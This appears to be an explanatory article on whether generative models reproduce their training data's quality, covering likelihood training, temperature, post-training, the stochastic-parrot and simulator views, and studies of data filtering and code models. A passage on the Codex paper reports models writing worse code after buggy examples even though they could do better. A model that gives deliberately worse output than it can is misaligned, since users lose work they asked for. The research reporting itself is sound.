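# Whether generative models aim at good output or reproduce the quality of their training data

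## What likelihood training asks of a generator

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, pictures, sound or other data resembling a collection of examples. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce pictures from written descriptions. In the first stage of building such a model, developers gather a very large body of existing material and adjust the model to give that material as high a probability as possible. This is called likelihood training, and a language model that has had no other training is called a base model.

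A corpus from the web contains both correct and incorrect proofs, careful prose and a great deal of filler, and likelihood training treats all of it alike, as data to match. Systems that began this way nonetheless write working code and produce convincing pictures, and people disagree about why. The systems may reproduce quality that was already in the data, or something in how they are made may push them towards good output. Much of the disagreement depends on what the first stage of training favours, which can be worked out exactly.

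### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces about the length of a word. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, a post by the blogger BorisTheBrave, describes how developers cut a text into training pairs, each made of a stretch of text, called the context, and the token that follows it. "The cat sat on the mat" gives "The" followed by "cat", then "The cat" followed by "sat", and so on. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that came next in the text a little more probable, and it repeats this process tens of trillions of times.

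To generate text, a program runs the model once for each new token. The network produces a raw score for every possible token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A greedy decoder instead takes the most probable token every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that under sampling any of the other tokens can turn up, because each keeps a positive probability.

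Each step takes account of everything before it, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A program that predicts only the next token defines a probability for every possible essay. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls next-word prediction and the modelling of whole texts almost equivalent. The exception is an unusual case in which the model may never stop writing.

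### The loss and its minimum

Take a single context. Write p(y) for how often the continuation y follows it in the data, and q(y) for the probability that the model gives to y. The loss that training lowers is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

In words, it is the average, over what the data contain, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to it. Adding and subtracting the term Σ p(y) log p(y) splits the loss into two parts:

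H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The part H(p) is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the continuation is. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies the same loss to simulated sprays of particles, calls it the irreducible loss. The other part, D(p‖q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model, the only part that training can lower. It cannot fall below zero. Since log z is never more than z − 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)], is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when q(y) = p(y) for every y, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

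Suppose that in some corpus the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" 60% of the time, "Sydney" 30% and "Melbourne" 10%. The entropy of these frequencies, computed with natural logarithms, is 0.898 nats. Three models might assign the following probabilities.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the corpus | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.898 |
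| Guesses evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.099 |
| Almost always right | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.854 |

The model that gives the right answer 98 times in 100 has the worst loss of the three, much worse than the one that guesses blindly. If it gave the right answer every time, its loss would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to other continuations that appear in the corpus. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this pressure mode covering, meaning that a model that minimises this divergence has to put some probability wherever there are data.

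Nothing in the formula refers to geography. If someone swapped "Canberra" and "Sydney" throughout the corpus, the formula would keep the same form and the best model would output "Sydney" 60% of the time. Truth, usefulness and beauty can affect the loss only by changing how often an answer appears in the corpus. They often do, since a true answer is often more common than any single false one.

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) reaches the same point by rewriting the training step as if it were reinforcement learning, in which outputs receive a numerical reward. The implied reward for the token in the training text is 1/q(y), where q(y) is the probability the model gave it, so the reward is larger when the model thought the token less likely. Any other token receives zero. If the text reads "Sydney", the model is rewarded for "Sydney" and not for "Canberra". The alternatives lose probability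 only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

A loss on single tokens also determines the shape of longer passages, at least at its minimum. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that the divergences at each position, averaged over texts from the data, add up to the divergence over the whole text. A model with no error at any token therefore has no error over whole essays, and it reproduces their arguments and mistakes as often as they appear in the corpus.

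*Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (Kim, de Wynter and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently flexible network has some parameter setting that brings the divergence below any given positive bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that training finds that setting. The paper nevertheless relies on this idea in practice, using text generated by a model as a stand-in for the model's original training corpus.

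Developers have only a finite sample from the data distribution. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, notes that an unrestricted model would reach its lowest loss by putting all its probability on the training examples. Real models write new sentences because their architecture, limited capacity and training process keep them from that solution. The loss does not determine what a model outputs in a context that no training text contained, so the quality of its output there depends on how the network generalises.

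### Removing noise from pictures

Diffusion models, which underlie leading image generators, look quite different from next-token predictors. To train one, developers take a picture x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ runs from nearly 1, where the picture is almost clean, to nearly 0, where only noise remains. The network takes the mixture and the noise level and estimates ε, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate. In generation, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until a picture is left.

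Estimating the noise is linked to likelihood because the estimate, rescaled and with its sign reversed, points from the noisy picture towards pictures that are more probable under the data, as Pham explains. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) showed that a particular weighted sum of the errors at different noise levels is an upper limit on the negative log-likelihood, the same quantity that a language model's training lowers. Lowering this sum therefore approximately maximises likelihood. The resulting models matched the best autoregressive models of the time (which generate piece by piece, as language models do) on standard likelihood tests with small pictures.

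Developers usually choose other weights, though, based on how the generated pictures look. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, found that all the common diffusion losses are the likelihood bound with different weights on different noise levels. Equal weights give the plain bound. A popular version puts most weight where picture and noise are about equally strong, and versions of this sort had produced better sample scores than the plain bound on FID, a statistic that compares a batch of generated pictures with real ones. The choice of weights therefore does bring a preference for good-looking output into training, but its effect is limited. The best estimate of the noise at each level is the same whatever weight that level carries, so a network of unlimited capacity would learn the same estimates under any of these losses.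 For a limited network, the weights determine which noise levels it handles more accurately, but it is still approximating the data.

### Temperature

Users rarely sample from the bare probabilities. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which reshapes them before the program draws a token. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give the formula in two equivalent forms. One divides every logit by T before applying the softmax, and the other works on the probabilities directly:

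q_T(y) = q(y)^(1/T) / Σ q(y′)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probabilities in the Australian example, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum gives roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 0.25 the probability of "Canberra" reaches 0.94. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, and the limit is greedy decoding. As T grows, the probability of each of the three answers approaches one third.

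Lowering the temperature raised the share of correct answers here only because the correct answer was already the most probable. Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidates. If the two cities were swapped in the corpus, a temperature of 0.5 would cut "Canberra" from 30% to 20%.

When the output is longer than one token, sharpening each token separately differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that ten equally likely endings can follow A but only one can follow B. The most probable text begins with B and has probability 0.4, while each text that begins with A has probability 0.06. A per-token temperature of 0.5 still raises the probability of A to 69%, whereas applying the same temperature to whole texts would raise the probability of B to 82%. Practitioners use the per-token version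 because sharpening whole texts would require a sum over every possible text. Mattei and Loureiro construct a toy language model in which lowering the per-token temperature, over part of its range, makes the output as a whole more varied.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues documents. To get a system that answers questions and follows instructions, developers add further stages, known together as post-training.

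Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect instructions with good responses and continue training the model on them. As Wagner and Abend stress, the loss is still cross-entropy. Only the data are new, and because people selected the responses for helpfulness, a model that matches them is more helpful. A model now achieves the lowest loss by reproducing the demonstrations at their own level of quality, which can worsen its fit to the earlier training data. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open Llama 2 model on mathematics problems with a standard method, its score on one test of factual questions fell from 16.9 to 1.5.

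Reinforcement learning changes the kind of loss as well as the data. The model generates complete responses, a judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the judge is usually a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences to predict which output they would choose. Where a program can check the answer, for instance with an answer key, a unit test for code or a proof checker, developers instead use the result of that check, called a verifiable reward. Training stages vary between laboratories. Kim and colleagues also list direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and on-policy distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs with guidance from a teacher model.

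Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show how much the two kinds of target differ. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that has matched a faithful record of tosses outputs "heads" 70% of the time, and it guesses unseen tosses correctly 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always outputs "heads" is right 70% of the time. Training with cross-entropy on the record leads to the matching model, while rewarding correct guesses leads to the model that always outputs "heads". In its simplest form, reward training favours putting all probability on the top-scoring response, though in practice developers add a penalty for moving far from the model they started with.

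The two can still coincide. If the training text consists of sensible people's guesses about the coin, rather than a record of how it fell, then nearly all of those people wrote "heads", and a model that matches them will too. What a model learns from likelihood training depends on the kind of text that follows a given context in the training data.

### Two words that need pinning down

"Quality" has no meaning in these comparisons until someone names a judge. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, a study of models that learn chess from records of human games, write it as a function r(x, y), which assigns a score to output y for input x. The quality of a model f is then its average score, over the inputs in some test and over the outputs that the model produces for them:

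R(f) = average over x of [ average over y drawn from f(y | x) of r(x, y) ]

If a judge gives 1 for the true capital and 0 for any other answer, the model that matches the invented corpus scores 0.60 at temperature 1 and 0.78 at temperature 0.5. A linguist who wanted the output to show how often people get the capital wrong would prefer temperature 1. Judges of code can disagree too, since a program can pass every unit test and still displease the engineer who has to maintain it.

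"Optimise" causes more confusion, because writers use it for three different things. The first is training, in which an algorithm changes the model's parameters to lower a loss. Base models are optimised in this sense as much as any other model, and their loss is the cross-entropy, which contains no r. The second is selecting among outputs by their score, as when someone generates twenty programs, runs the tests and keeps one that passes, without changing the model. The third is reinforcement learning, which combines selection with training by scoring outputs and then changing the parameters to make high scores more frequent.

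To say that a system itself pursues a goal is a further claim. It means that the running system picks its outputs because of where they lead, and would pick different ones if the route to the same end changed. The chess program Stockfish, which Zhang and colleagues used as an opponent for their models, does something like this in a way that can be inspected. It searches through possible continuations and plays the move favoured by its evaluation of the resulting positions. A network trained with reinforcement learning may or may not work like that inside. BorisTheBrave writes that after this stage a language model no longer tries to predict any particular token and instead makes choices that lead to good outcomes. The claim about prediction follows from the change of loss, but the claim about choices, taken literally, is about the running system, and a description of the training procedure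 cannot establish it.

There are three views of where good output comes from. The first is that a generator reproduces the average quality of its training data. The second is that it matches the quality its context implies, so it continues an expert's text expertly and a beginner's text clumsily. The third is that modern systems produce good output because their developers have optimised them against a reward.

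## The view that a generator reproduces the quality of its data

If training rewards only a match with the data, a generator's output should be about as good as the data and no better. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They called this a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means random.

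The nickname "stochastic parrot" refers mostly to the claim that no one intends to communicate anything through a language model's text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender and her co-authors, also argues that a model trained on the web will reproduce the web's biases and may amplify them, because the web over-represents some people's views and contains a great deal of abuse. The paper urges developers to spend more effort on choosing and documenting their data. It quotes the researchers Birhane and Prabhu, who wrote of feeding AI systems on the world's beauty, ugliness and cruelty that "expecting it to reflect only the beauty is a fantasy".

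Bender's 2026 essay *Stochastic Parrots* still describes systems that closely model which bits of words occur together in their input. In a lecture covered by a student newspaper, The Student Life, in *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that a model's correct output is correct "just by chance" and compared asking it questions to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. A sampled answer is a random draw, but a well-trained model's odds follow how people answered that particular question, whereas a Magic 8 Ball has the same odds whatever the question. If nearly all of those people answered correctly, nearly every draw will be correct too. The view that quality comes from the data therefore implies that output will be reliable wherever the data are reliable.

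In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Chiang (2023) compared the chatbot to a photocopier. In 2013 a German construction company found that its Xerox machine had changed the room sizes on a floor plan. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13 because the machine saved space by storing one image for patches that looked alike. Chiang argued that a language model is a similarly compressed copy of the web. He likened hallucinations, its plausible but false statements, to the wrong room sizes because both are legible and a reader can detect them only by checking the original.

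A copy of this kind can only lose quality. Chiang said the comparison would no longer apply if models began producing text good enough to train new models on. Developers now do train models on text that models wrote, so by this test the comparison holds up less well than it did. However, a developer who first selects the good text is adding a judgement that is not part of photocopying.

A blog post by the professor David Schraub, *What Quality of Language Will LLMs Converge On?* (2023), asked whether language models would surpass all human writers, as chess engines surpassed all human players, or would only come closer to the aggregate of everyone who writes. Schraub expected the second, because aiming for the most likely text is different from aiming for the best. In Schraub's view, a chess program that always played the move most people would choose would be well above average but would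 still lose to the best players. Because writing has no equivalent of checkmate to aim at, Schraub expected better models to converge on the median.

"Average", "median" and "most likely" are easy to confuse. If half the essays in a corpus are superb and half are dreadful, a model that matches the corpus writes a superb essay half the time and a dreadful one the other half. Its average score is mediocre, though it never writes a mediocre essay. Likelihood training directly supports a claim about that average score. Schraub's chess program differs from such a model because it always chooses the most common move, which amounts to sampling at a temperature of zero.

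### A ceiling of one quarter

More recently, David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, has tried to calculate the limit. He argues that large language models can never score above 0.25 on a creativity scale from 0 to 1. In a 2025 press release from the University of South Australia, he says that a language model "will always produce something average". The abstract of the preprint, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, places the limit at the boundary between everyday and professional creativity.

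Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the calculation. Creativity is effectiveness multiplied by novelty. "Mat" is an effective way to finish "The cat sat on the", but everyone expects it, while "red wrench" is novel and makes little sense. Cropley therefore treats novelty as whatever effectiveness leaves over. With effectiveness written as E, creativity is:

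E × (1 − E) = 1/4 − (E − 1/2)²

This is never more than one quarter, and it reaches one quarter when E is one half.

The algebra is right, but the ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that novelty equals one minus effectiveness. Human writing would have the same ceiling if scored by that rule. The rule also treats a word's probability as a measure of how well it works, but an unexpected word can be the right one. And a trade-off at each word does not carry over to whole texts. If every word in a hundred-word poem had a probability of one half, the poem would have a probability of less than one in 10³⁰, so a text can be extremely unusual even if none of its words are. Dolan adds that the analysis assumes simple sampling methods and leaves the effect of reinforcement learning to future research.

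### Why a perfect imitator scores the average

Zhang and colleagues supply a much better argument, as the first proposition of their paper on models that learn from human experts. Suppose that k sources produced the training data, and that each question x went to one of them, chosen at random with equal probability. If source i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y | x), then the frequency of y in the data is the average over the sources:

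f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

A perfectly trained model reproduces these frequencies, so it is f̄ itself. Sampled at temperature 1, it earns an average score on question x of Σ f̄(y | x) r(x, y), where r is the judge's score for each answer. Putting the definition of f̄ into this sum splits it into k parts, one for each source:

Σ f̄(y | x) r(x, y) = (1/k) · [Σ f₁(y | x) r(x, y) + … + Σ fₖ(y | x) r(x, y)]

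Each part is the average score of one source on that question. Averaging both sides over all the questions in a test gives the overall scores:

R(model) = (1/k) · [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)]

An average is never larger than the largest number that goes into it, so the model cannot score higher than its best source. It matches the best source only if all the sources score the same.

Suppose three authors, who are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, each answer the same 1,000 questions. The corpus then holds 900 + 600 + 300 = 1,800 correct answers out of 3,000. A model that reproduces the quality of this corpus is right 60% of the time, twice as often as the worst author but much less often than the best. Generating an answer from the model is like picking one of the three authors at random and letting that author reply.

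The proposition holds for any judge, whether it scores truth, elegance or spelling. It also implies that choosing better sources can improve a model. The same model would be right 75% of the time without the third author's answers, and 90% of the time with only the first author's.

### Changing only the data

Researchers can test this view by training the same model on better and worse data, as Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did for code in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions from a public archive and checked them with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known faults. Its 686 rules mostly concern security but also cover faults such as leaving a file open. Semgrep found faults in 4.98% of the functions and syntax errors in another 0.84%.

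The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the full set and another on the set without the flagged functions. Both copies wrote functions for the same 551,641 new descriptions and attempted HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests.

| | Faults found by Semgrep | Syntax errors | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
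| Full training set | 4.98% | 0.84% | not applicable |
| Model before fine-tuning | 7.09% | 15.45% | 39% |
| Model tuned on the full set | 5.85% | 7.13% | 51% |
| Model tuned on the cleaned set | 2.16% | 6.68% | 50% |

The faults largely fit the view that a generator reproduces the quality of its data. The model tuned on the full set produced them at nearly the same rate as they appeared in that set. Removing about one function in seventeen from the training set cut the model's rate by more than half, with no significant change in how many problems it solved. The remaining faults may come from the model's earlier training, which the cleaning did not affect.

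As well as inheriting the flaws of its data, a model's output can have others. The syntax errors were more than eight times as common in the output as in the data, and removing every one that Semgrep had found from the training set barely reduced them, so most of them come from the model rather than the data. Even among the faults, Improta and colleagues found some kinds that people rarely write, such as an "if" statement whose two branches do the same thing.

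Results for ordinary text are similar, though the effects are smaller. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports training versions of Google's Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens of web text. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample of the same size. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compared models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on text from different quality bands, and found that accuracy rose 6% from the lowest band to the highest.

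Curation can also make up for quantity in fine-tuning. *ZGCM-1* (2026) fine-tuned the same base model on differently filtered sets of example conversations. The model trained on the most strictly filtered set, with about 1.15 million examples, averaged 68.83 over six tests, while the one trained on a looser set of 1.83 million averaged 67.98. The stricter set improved the average by less than one point, with better results on general reasoning but worse results on mathematics.

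These filters may not measure quality in the ordinary sense. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) trained models on data from each level of a quality scale and tested them on every level. When the scale was made by scrambling text to different degrees, training on better data generally improved results on worse data too. This pattern disappeared when a classifier ranked the data, as in much practical filtering. Such a classifier selects documents that resemble a chosen reference set, and a model trained on them may do well on tests simply because the tests also resemble that set.

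### What the proof assumes

The proposition is a theorem about an idealised case, and each of its assumptions fails somewhere in practice.

This view assumes that training stops once the model has matched the data. Zhang and colleagues set later stages aside in a footnote, but people often apply the same reasoning to finished chatbots. In 2025 the Atlantic writer Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models "mimic and mirror". Kelsey Piper objects, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), that this describes only a base model, which hasn't gone through those later stages. When Piper prompted GPT-2, a small, old base model, with "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with invented political history. Chatbots answer the question because developers train them further.

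Supervised fine-tuning after pretraining is still imitation, so the model remains limited by the average quality of its sources, who are now the people who wrote the demonstrations instead of web authors. Reinforcement learning removes this limit. It makes high-scoring answers more frequent, so the model no longer matches any mixture of its sources.

The proof also assumes that the model fits the data perfectly. If the fit is imperfect, the score can fall below the average of the sources, as the syntax errors show. It could in principle also rise above the average, if the model happened to give wrong answers less probability than they have in the data, but the loss penalises that as much as any other mismatch. The proof also requires that every test question could have occurred in training, because the sources have no average to reproduce on a question that none of them would ever have met.

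Temperature affects the quality of a model's output even when the model fits its data perfectly. Suppose the three authors' errors are careless slips that are equally likely on every question. The correct answer then has a probability of 60% every time, so a program that always gives the most probable answer is right on every question and beats the best author. If the most common answer is instead a shared misconception, the same program is always wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outperforms its best source at a low enough temperature if and only if always giving the most probable answer would. Some of their chess models outplayed everyone in their training data this way.

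The remaining assumption is that all the sources answer the same questions in a fixed mix. The shares need not be equal. If sources that are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time wrote 50%, 30% and 20% of the answers to every question, the model would be right 69% of the time, still below the best of them. But the limit disappears if the shares change from one question to the next. A geographer who is right about geography 90% of the time and about medicine 30%, and a doctor with the opposite record, would each score 60% on a test that covers both subjects equally. If the geographer wrote all the geography in the corpus and the doctor all the medicine, a perfect imitator would score 90% at temperature 1, without any later training.

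The web is more like this second case, since people tend to write about what they know. This also means bad text should do little harm as long as a model can tell it apart from good text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested how far this holds. They took a raw sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 50.4% and 2.1% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often with many passes over the same text, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner writing.

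The smallest models did better with filtered data. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw sample if they were trained for long enough. The researchers then added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. After enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with moderate amounts of this shuffled text than without it. Shuffled sentences still put "France" near "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently learn from that without picking up the random word order.

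Filtering is still useful today. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would outperform training on data from a standard filter only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. They also measure how well a model predicts good text from good text, which differs from the quality of what it writes freely. But a simple version of the inheritance view, in which every bad page makes the output slightly worse, cannot explain why adding nonsense would help.

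Other evidence suggests that labeling poor data works better than discarding it. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained on text with quality labels did better when the poorer text stayed in the corpus under its own label. Training on the top tier alone made results worse beyond about 10²¹ operations, probably because the same good text had to be repeated too often.

Wrong answers that look just like right ones should still harm a model. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn "The capital of France is Copenhagen" if the sentence appears often enough in its training data, because nothing in the context distinguishes it from a true sentence. They think Common Crawl contains fairly few such errors. When they had a language model check pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least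 ten to one.

At the first word of a document, the model has no context to tell it whether the text is real or shuffled, so it can only reproduce the mix of the two. When the researchers scored only that word, the advantage from adding shuffled text disappeared.

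## The view that a generator matches the quality its context implies

A few sentences of a text usually reveal a good deal about its author. A program with clear variable names and sensible comments probably came from an experienced programmer, and the rest of it is probably good too. A model trained to predict text can lower its loss by using such clues. If it does, the average quality of its training data determines the quality of its output only when the context contains few clues. After a sloppy opening, the model may write much worse than it can, because the best prediction is more sloppy text.

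The pseudonymous writer janus gave this idea its best-known form in the essay "Simulators", which the blog Astral Codex Ten dates to September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Until then, writers on AI safety had mostly discussed imagined designs, such as an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, fits none of these designs.

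janus called a trained predictor a simulator, and the characters and events in its text simulacra. The comparison is with physics. The same laws govern a falling stone and a chess player's hand, and the laws have no stake in who wins the game. In the same way, janus thought, one model can produce a general's plans, the enemy's reply or a list of dates without having the aims of anyone it writes about.

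Likelihood training rewards realism, so a model has to reproduce the mistakes that the people it predicts would make. A better predictor does not automatically write better, because it also gets better at predicting weak writers. janus therefore thought that tests of base models understate their ability. A low score may mean only that a poor answer was a plausible continuation of the prompt, and a user who wants a good answer has to write an opening that a good answer would naturally follow.

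### Averaging over possible authors

A later post, *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, agrees with several of janus's points but objects to the word "simulation", which suggests that the model settles on one scene and plays it out. Its example is a news story that opens with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The post estimates from a few samples that an OpenAI model put about 90% probability on the story coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. But nothing in the opening shows which of The Onion's writers produced it, or when, so the model's prediction for the next word has to average over many possibilities. One reader replied that they had always pictured a spread of possible worlds that narrows as the prompt supplies more information, so the two sides differ mainly over wording on this point.

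The average is easy to write down. Let a stand for a type of author, x for the context and y for the continuation. Then

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · p(y | a, x)

The weight p(a | x) is the probability that an author of type a wrote the context. Bayes' rule gives it from how common each type is and how likely each type was to write x:

p(a | x) = p(a) · p(x | a) / Σ_b p(b) · p(x | b)

The weights here change with each new piece of text, whereas they were the same for every question in the proof that a perfect imitator scores the average of its sources. For a perfect predictor of a corpus that such authors wrote, these equations follow from the rules of probability, whether or not the network contains anything like a list of authors. How closely real models follow them is an empirical question.

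Suppose that careful and careless programmers are equally common in a corpus. Careful ones make an error in 5% of their functions and careless ones in 30%. With no context, the next function has an error 17.5% of the time. Now suppose that the context contains one function with a visible bug. A careless author was six times as likely to write it, so the probability of a careless author rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. The expected error rate for the next function becomes 0.86 × 30% + 0.14 × 5%, about 26%. The same calculation works for other contexts:

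| Functions already in the context | Probability that the author is careless | Expected error rate of the next function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17.5% |
| One correct | 42% | 15.6% |
| Ten correct | 5% | 6.1% |
| One with a bug | 86% | 26.4% |
| Two with bugs | 97% | 29.3% |

One bug is stronger evidence about who wrote the code than one correct function, because even the careless author gets 70% of functions right. The model's error rate stays between the careful author's 5% and the careless author's 30%, since the context can only shift weight between authors in the corpus. The same model errs 26% of the time after a bug and 6% of the time after ten correct functions, so in that sense it can write better code than it produces after a bug.

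This assumes that the model can tell buggy code from correct code. A predictor too weak to do so should stay at 17.5%. Larger models predict better, so they should react more strongly to subtle mistakes in their context.

### Continuing its own text

When a model writes something long, most of its context soon consists of its own output. Under ideal prediction, this makes some runs worse and others better but leaves the average error rate unchanged. In the example, 17.5% of runs begin with a bug and continue at an error rate of 26.4%, while the other 82.5% continue at 15.6%. The weighted average is 17.5%, the same error rate as in the corpus.

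*Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* points out that this guarantee holds only for a perfect predictor, and that an almost perfect one can go badly wrong. For example, a good model could be modified to give a 1% probability at every step to a new token that never occurs in the corpus, with the other probabilities scaled down to make room. This would raise the loss by only about 0.01 nats per token, but 99.996% of the 1,000-token texts the model generates would contain the new token. Because no training text contains it, whatever the model writes afterwards cannot affect the loss.

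Some gaps between what a model can check and what it can write need not worsen its predictions of real text at all. Imagine a corpus in which every text starts with 30 tokens of code computed from the 30 random tokens that follow, using a function that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. A model could easily check whether the two halves match but could not write a matching pair. It could therefore detect that it was reading its own output and behave in any way from then on, without affecting its predictions of real text. In practice, the post's author had often seen models sampled at temperature 1 fall into repetitive loops that people almost never write, but was unsure whether this gap was the cause.

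Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a deliberately simple task to measure the effect of a model's own mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, and asked them to keep a running total as one new word arrived each turn. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant 1% error rate, about half of the runs would still have been flawless after 69 turns, but even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the share of flawless runs fell below half within 15 turns.

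To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of earlier answers to control what share of them was wrong. With an entirely correct record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and using larger models did not prevent this. The researchers connect the result with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After a record full of mistakes, the most likely continuation is another mistake. This fits the idea that models match their context. However, if matching were the only cause, good and bad runs would balance out, so the fall in average accuracy needs some further cause, such as imperfect prediction.

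The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers trained these versions with reinforcement learning, which may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. A simpler possible explanation is that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context, and the models worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers. Deleting the history helped the ordinary models too.

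### Bugs in, bugs out

Code is a good place to test for context matching, because a program can count the errors. The earliest such experiment is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on Codex, OpenAI's family of GPT models trained further on public code. The researchers took 30 problems from HumanEval and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each, such as one with a loop that runs one step too few. They then gave Codex 158 HumanEval problems, each preceded by three examples with solutions that were correct in one condition and subtly wrong in another. The current problem was never among the examples, so nothing prevented Codex from solving it correctly.

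Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model, as one would expect if better predictors pick up subtler clues. Adding a comment that told Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped a little but did not close the gap. The researchers call such a model misaligned, meaning that it gives a worse output even though it could give the better one and could tell which the user wants. They thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts had merely confused Codex by being unusual, because public code contains many similar mistakes.

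Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found a far larger drop, though their design makes it harder to interpret. They took correct HumanEval solutions, reversed one operator in each, for instance changing a plus to a minus, and cut the program off after the altered line. Two CodeGen models and two InCoder models then completed the resulting 1,896 fragments. Their first attempts passed the tests 41.1% to 54.9% of the time when they started from the original code, but only 0.5% to 3.1% of the time when they started from the altered code. With no partial code, they passed 3.9% to 9.3% of the time.

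In this test the wrong line stays in the program, so a continuation that would have been correct after the original opening usually fails after the altered one. The score can therefore collapse even if the model's output is unaffected by the change. Dinh and colleagues inspected samples from the larger CodeGen model and found that the common completions stayed the same in 90% of the fragments. If the model had inferred a careless author, its completions would have changed. These results are weak evidence for context matching, and mainly show that the models failed to detect a wrong operator or could not work around it.

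Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, looked at ordinary code instead. They collected 100,000 functions from public Python projects, gave CodeGen models everything in the file up to the function's body and sampled ten completions for each. A program called Pyflakes then searched both the context and the completion for common faults. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a fault in the context went with far more faults of the same type in the completion:

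| Fault | Rate when the context has the same fault | Rate when it does not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 26.3% | 3.4% | 7.8 |
| Unused variable | 14.1% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Name redefined before any use | 2.4% | 0.1% | 21.2 |
| Local variable used before its definition | 7.0% | 0.06% | 108.7 |
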